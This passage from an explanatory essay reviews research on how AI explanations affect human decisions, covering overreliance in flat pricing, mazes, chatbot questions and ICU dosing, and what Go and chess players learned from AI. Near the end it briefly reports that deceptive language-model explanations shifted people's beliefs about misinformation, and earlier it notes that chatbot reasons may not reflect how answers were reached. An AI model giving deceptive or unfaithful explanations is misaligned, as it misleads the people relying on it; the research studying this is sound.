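The Kenyan results partly support Talbert, since disclosure led to gaming and reduced accuracy. They also suggest that the second condition is too narrow, because participants needed no technical ability to respond to a formula written in plain words and shown with a calculator. Without disclosure, the people most likely to beat the system are those with the time and skill to work it out, like the con artist with 30 SIM cards.

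Regulators could also act on Talbert's third condition directly by asking lenders to measure things closer to what they care about. A lender that scored people on texts would have good reason to hide its rule, but if it scored them on whether they paid their bills, it could publish most of the rule, because many people trying to raise their scores would do so by paying their bills.

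## How explanations change the decisions of people who use AI

Explanations also reach people who use AI to make decisions about others. A loan officer might see a model's recommendation with reasons for it, and then decide whether to follow it. She can go wrong by accepting bad advice, which is overreliance, or by rejecting good advice. For a yes-or-no decision,

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

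where p is the share of the advice that is right, a is how often she accepts right advice and b is how often she accepts wrong advice.

Suppose a bank's model is right about 80% of applicants, and the officer using it accepts 85% of its right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. She follows the model in 78% of cases and decides correctly in 78%. After the bank adds explanations, she accepts 90% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. She now follows the model in 86% of cases but still decides correctly in only 78%. A bank that measured only how often its staff followed the model might think the explanations had worked. Human oversight, which Buijsman (2026) thinks matters as well as accuracy, depends largely on staff rejecting the model's wrong recommendations.

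### Clear models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In the first, everyone who had a model saw the same flats and the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two facts about each flat or eight, and whether people could see its formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

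People who saw the short formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight facts. On average, everyone would have done better by copying the model.

The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it much too high because it added value for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

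The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the flat. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a formula did no worse than the others. In the fourth, people with a formula again did worse, but the gap largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

Readable models can still reveal their flaws to people who audit them. The researchers knew about the bathroom problem because they had read the formula, and they invented the strange flat to exploit it. Caruana's team found the asthma error in their pneumonia model in much the same way. Someone using a model to price a dozen flats is concentrating on the flats rather than looking for flaws in the model. A lender might do best to give the formula to its auditors and warn its loan officers when an application is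 unusual.

### Reasons that make advice more convincing

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would raise their scores. In one study of fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone was right 87% of the time, and people with an AI that explained its advice were right 75% of the time.

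Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

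On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation made no real difference (88%), and it had no significant benefit on the other two tasks. For reviews, explanations written by a person did not significantly improve on the AI's own.

Explanations of the AI's preferred answer tended to help when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but people with explanations were about 5% more accurate on book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on book reviews and learned to rely on it less.

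The explanations in such experiments may contain useful information that people don't use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, one on deceptive text and one on sentiment. It estimated that using the explanations effectively could have made people roughly 10% more accurate in the first experiment and roughly 15% more accurate in the second than with the AI's prediction alone.

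### When a mistake is easy to see

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. They gave people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that picked the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only the AI's choice. Others also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

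Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, which were 50 squares wide. Solving a maze that size by hand takes a lot of work, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is much easier. When the AI described its route in words, such as "left, up, right", people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

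If checking always reveals the right exit, it is worthwhile when

effort of checking < chance that the AI is wrong × reward for a right answer

Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people either one cent or 50 cents for a right answer, and people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the payment was higher. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking an answer earns an average of 0.2 cents at the lower payment and 10 cents at the higher one.

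Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations because people can use the explanation to check the answer. If the route shown reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI's chosen exit is correct, however the AI found it. A loan officer who reads "refused because of high debts", by contrast, can check that the debts are high, but not whether the applicant would have defaulted.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides ways to reduce overreliance on AI into those that help people understand the system and those that encourage them to consider the evidence for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) tested the second approach on 199 people, using three designs that made them think before they could rely on the AI. These designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the worst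 ratings to the designs that reduced it most. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues reported that people overrelied on AI less when they saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest than when they saw all of it. If other experiments confirm this, an incomplete explanation may sometimes help people more than a complete one.

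### Explanations from language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked, though these reasons may not describe how the model reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how such reasons affect people. They gave 308 Americans hard factual questions with two possible answers, along with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot and how often they were right overall.

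| Shown with the answer | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People followed wrong answers so often even without an explanation because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow the chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the chatbot was right and gave no sources, 71% of people said they were likely to ask one after seeing only the answer, compared with 28% after also seeing an explanation.

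In a study of 308 people, links to sources in a chatbot's answers helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones, although 189 of them never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who ignored the links. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

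Three of the chatbot's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, it wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. With only three such explanations, differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. But the gap fits the maze results, since in both cases people could see the error in the explanation.

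More recent work has found much the same for predictions about people. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to judge whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

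No style of explanation made people noticeably more accurate. People followed the AI more when it gave neutral explanations, but much of the increase seemed to come from following wrong predictions. This resembles the example of the loan officer, who accepted more advice without making better decisions. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that more traditional explanations, based on rules or feature importance, often don't improve decisions either.

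Visible reasoning gives people more to check than a short justification does. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people a model's reasoning about whether something in a picture and caption was morally acceptable. Each person read one piece of reasoning, and many of the pieces contained errors the researchers had planted. People reported an error in 69% of the pieces with a contradiction and 66% with an invented detail, but only 39% with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound pieces.

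People were worst at noticing missing steps, which were also the most common error in the reasoning that the researchers collected from six models. A confident tone made people notice fewer errors but didn't change how much they agreed with the verdict. Moral questions are a hard test, because readers can't look up the right answer. But the researchers asked people directly whether the reasoning contained an error, and someone reading it for another purpose would probably miss more.

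Warnings have had mixed results. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people saw a disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words or advice that only implied its answer. Each method reduced overreliance in some settings, but none generally made people better at choosing when to rely on the AI. In some conditions, people became more confident after misjudging when to rely on it.

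### Doctors in intensive care

Most of these participants were members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks for small payments. Myura Nagendran and colleagues tested professionals in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). They showed 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer and asked them to choose doses of two drugs. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggestion, or an AI's suggestion with a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most.

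The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence. More experienced doctors were no less influenced. How useful doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations affected their prescriptions, so a hospital couldn't learn much about this effect by asking its staff.

The doctors weren't treating real patients, so the study shows how much the doses changed but not whether patients would have done better. It suggests that professionals can defer to a recommendation whether or not it comes with reasons.

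### What Go players learned from machines

Kulveit imagined a Go grandmaster who plays worse because he has to justify every move to outsiders. Real Go players have spent years studying programs that play better than they do, and their own play has improved.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's choice. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves not seen before in the recorded games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

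The study compares periods, so other changes in how professionals train could have contributed. It also can't fully distinguish between what players learned from the programs' moves and what they learned from the programs' evaluations. When AlphaGo beat a leading professional in March 2016, players could at first study little more than its games. Open programs such as Leela Zero, which appeared in late 2017, let them see far more. In a 2021 conference paper, Shin and two co-authors argued that players improved when they could observe the AI's reasoning, not just its actions. Players had also been studying for longer by then, so the timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

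A Go program shows its estimated chance of winning after each promising move, and the sequence of moves it predicts will follow. This "reasoning" is much less than full explainability, because it doesn't show why the program's network rates a position highly. But a player who doubts a recommendation can try as many other moves as they like and immediately see how the estimate changes.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

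Lisa Schut and colleagues looked inside the network itself in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, so it may have ideas that human players have never had. The researchers extracted some of these ideas in three steps:

1. They searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from worse ones. They called these patterns concepts.
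2. They kept concepts that another program could learn from examples and that were not typical of human games.
3. For each remaining concept, they picked chess positions that illustrated it well.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in some of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and finally tried new positions that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

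The researchers needed access to the network's internals to choose the lessons, but the grandmasters saw only positions and moves. Nobody defined the concepts for them, and some concepts may have no simple definition. People can therefore benefit from interpretability research without reading an explanation. But the study had only four players, so it can't separate the benefit of the chosen concepts from the benefit of practising with AlphaZero's moves.

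### When people defer and when they learn

The Go and chess players used AI to prepare, then chose their moves without it. A professional who copies a program's opening without understanding it will struggle as soon as the opponent plays something unexpected. A loan officer who sees an AI's recommendation on her screen can accept it every time and never have to judge an application without it. Players also get quick and fairly reliable feedback, while a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

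People tend to defer to an AI's answer when accepting it is easier than checking it. An explanation can make this worse by giving reasons for the answer without exposing its mistakes. It can reduce deference if it would reveal a mistake and the person has enough at stake to look for one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) similarly argues that different decisions may need different kinds of support.

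A complete explanation of a large model would take far too long to check for each decision. So, judging by the evidence from the mazes, most loan officers would ignore it and accept the recommendation. Full explainability would help them more if auditors used the complete explanation to find the model's weaknesses, and the officers saw a short warning when an application involved one of those weaknesses.

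The main experiments on how people rely on AI measured decisions made with the AI's help, so they can't show whether explanations taught people to make better decisions on their own. A bank could test this by giving some officers recommendations with explanations and others recommendations alone, then comparing the decisions the two groups make without the model.

### Whether explanations make people predictable

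Neither these experiments nor the studies of the AI assessment effect directly measured whether explanations make people more predictable, but some of the results offer indirect evidence. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people followed the chatbot's answer 72.7% of the time when it gave only an answer, and 80.5% when it added an explanation. Explanations therefore made people easier to predict, but only for an observer who could see the chatbot's answer and guessed that they would follow it.

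In a pilot study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the price of each flat before they saw a model's prediction for it. Those who had seen the simple, clear model on earlier flats gave first estimates closer to its predictions than other people did. The researchers suspect that they had learned the formula and were applying it. If so, anyone else who knew the formula could have forecast their estimates more accurately. But in the main experiments, people who saw this formula gave final estimates for ordinary flats that were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the opaque model.

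There is better evidence that explanations give influence to whoever provides the advice, since they often lead people to accept it even when it is wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones. In Marusich and colleagues' own experiment, however, people did not follow explanations meant to be extremely persuasive more than neutral ones, perhaps because they found the persuasive ones unconvincing.

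In Go, by contrast, players began to make more new moves. This would have made them harder to predict for an opponent who relied on old game records, but it might have made them easier to predict for an opponent with the same program, if the program recommended those moves.
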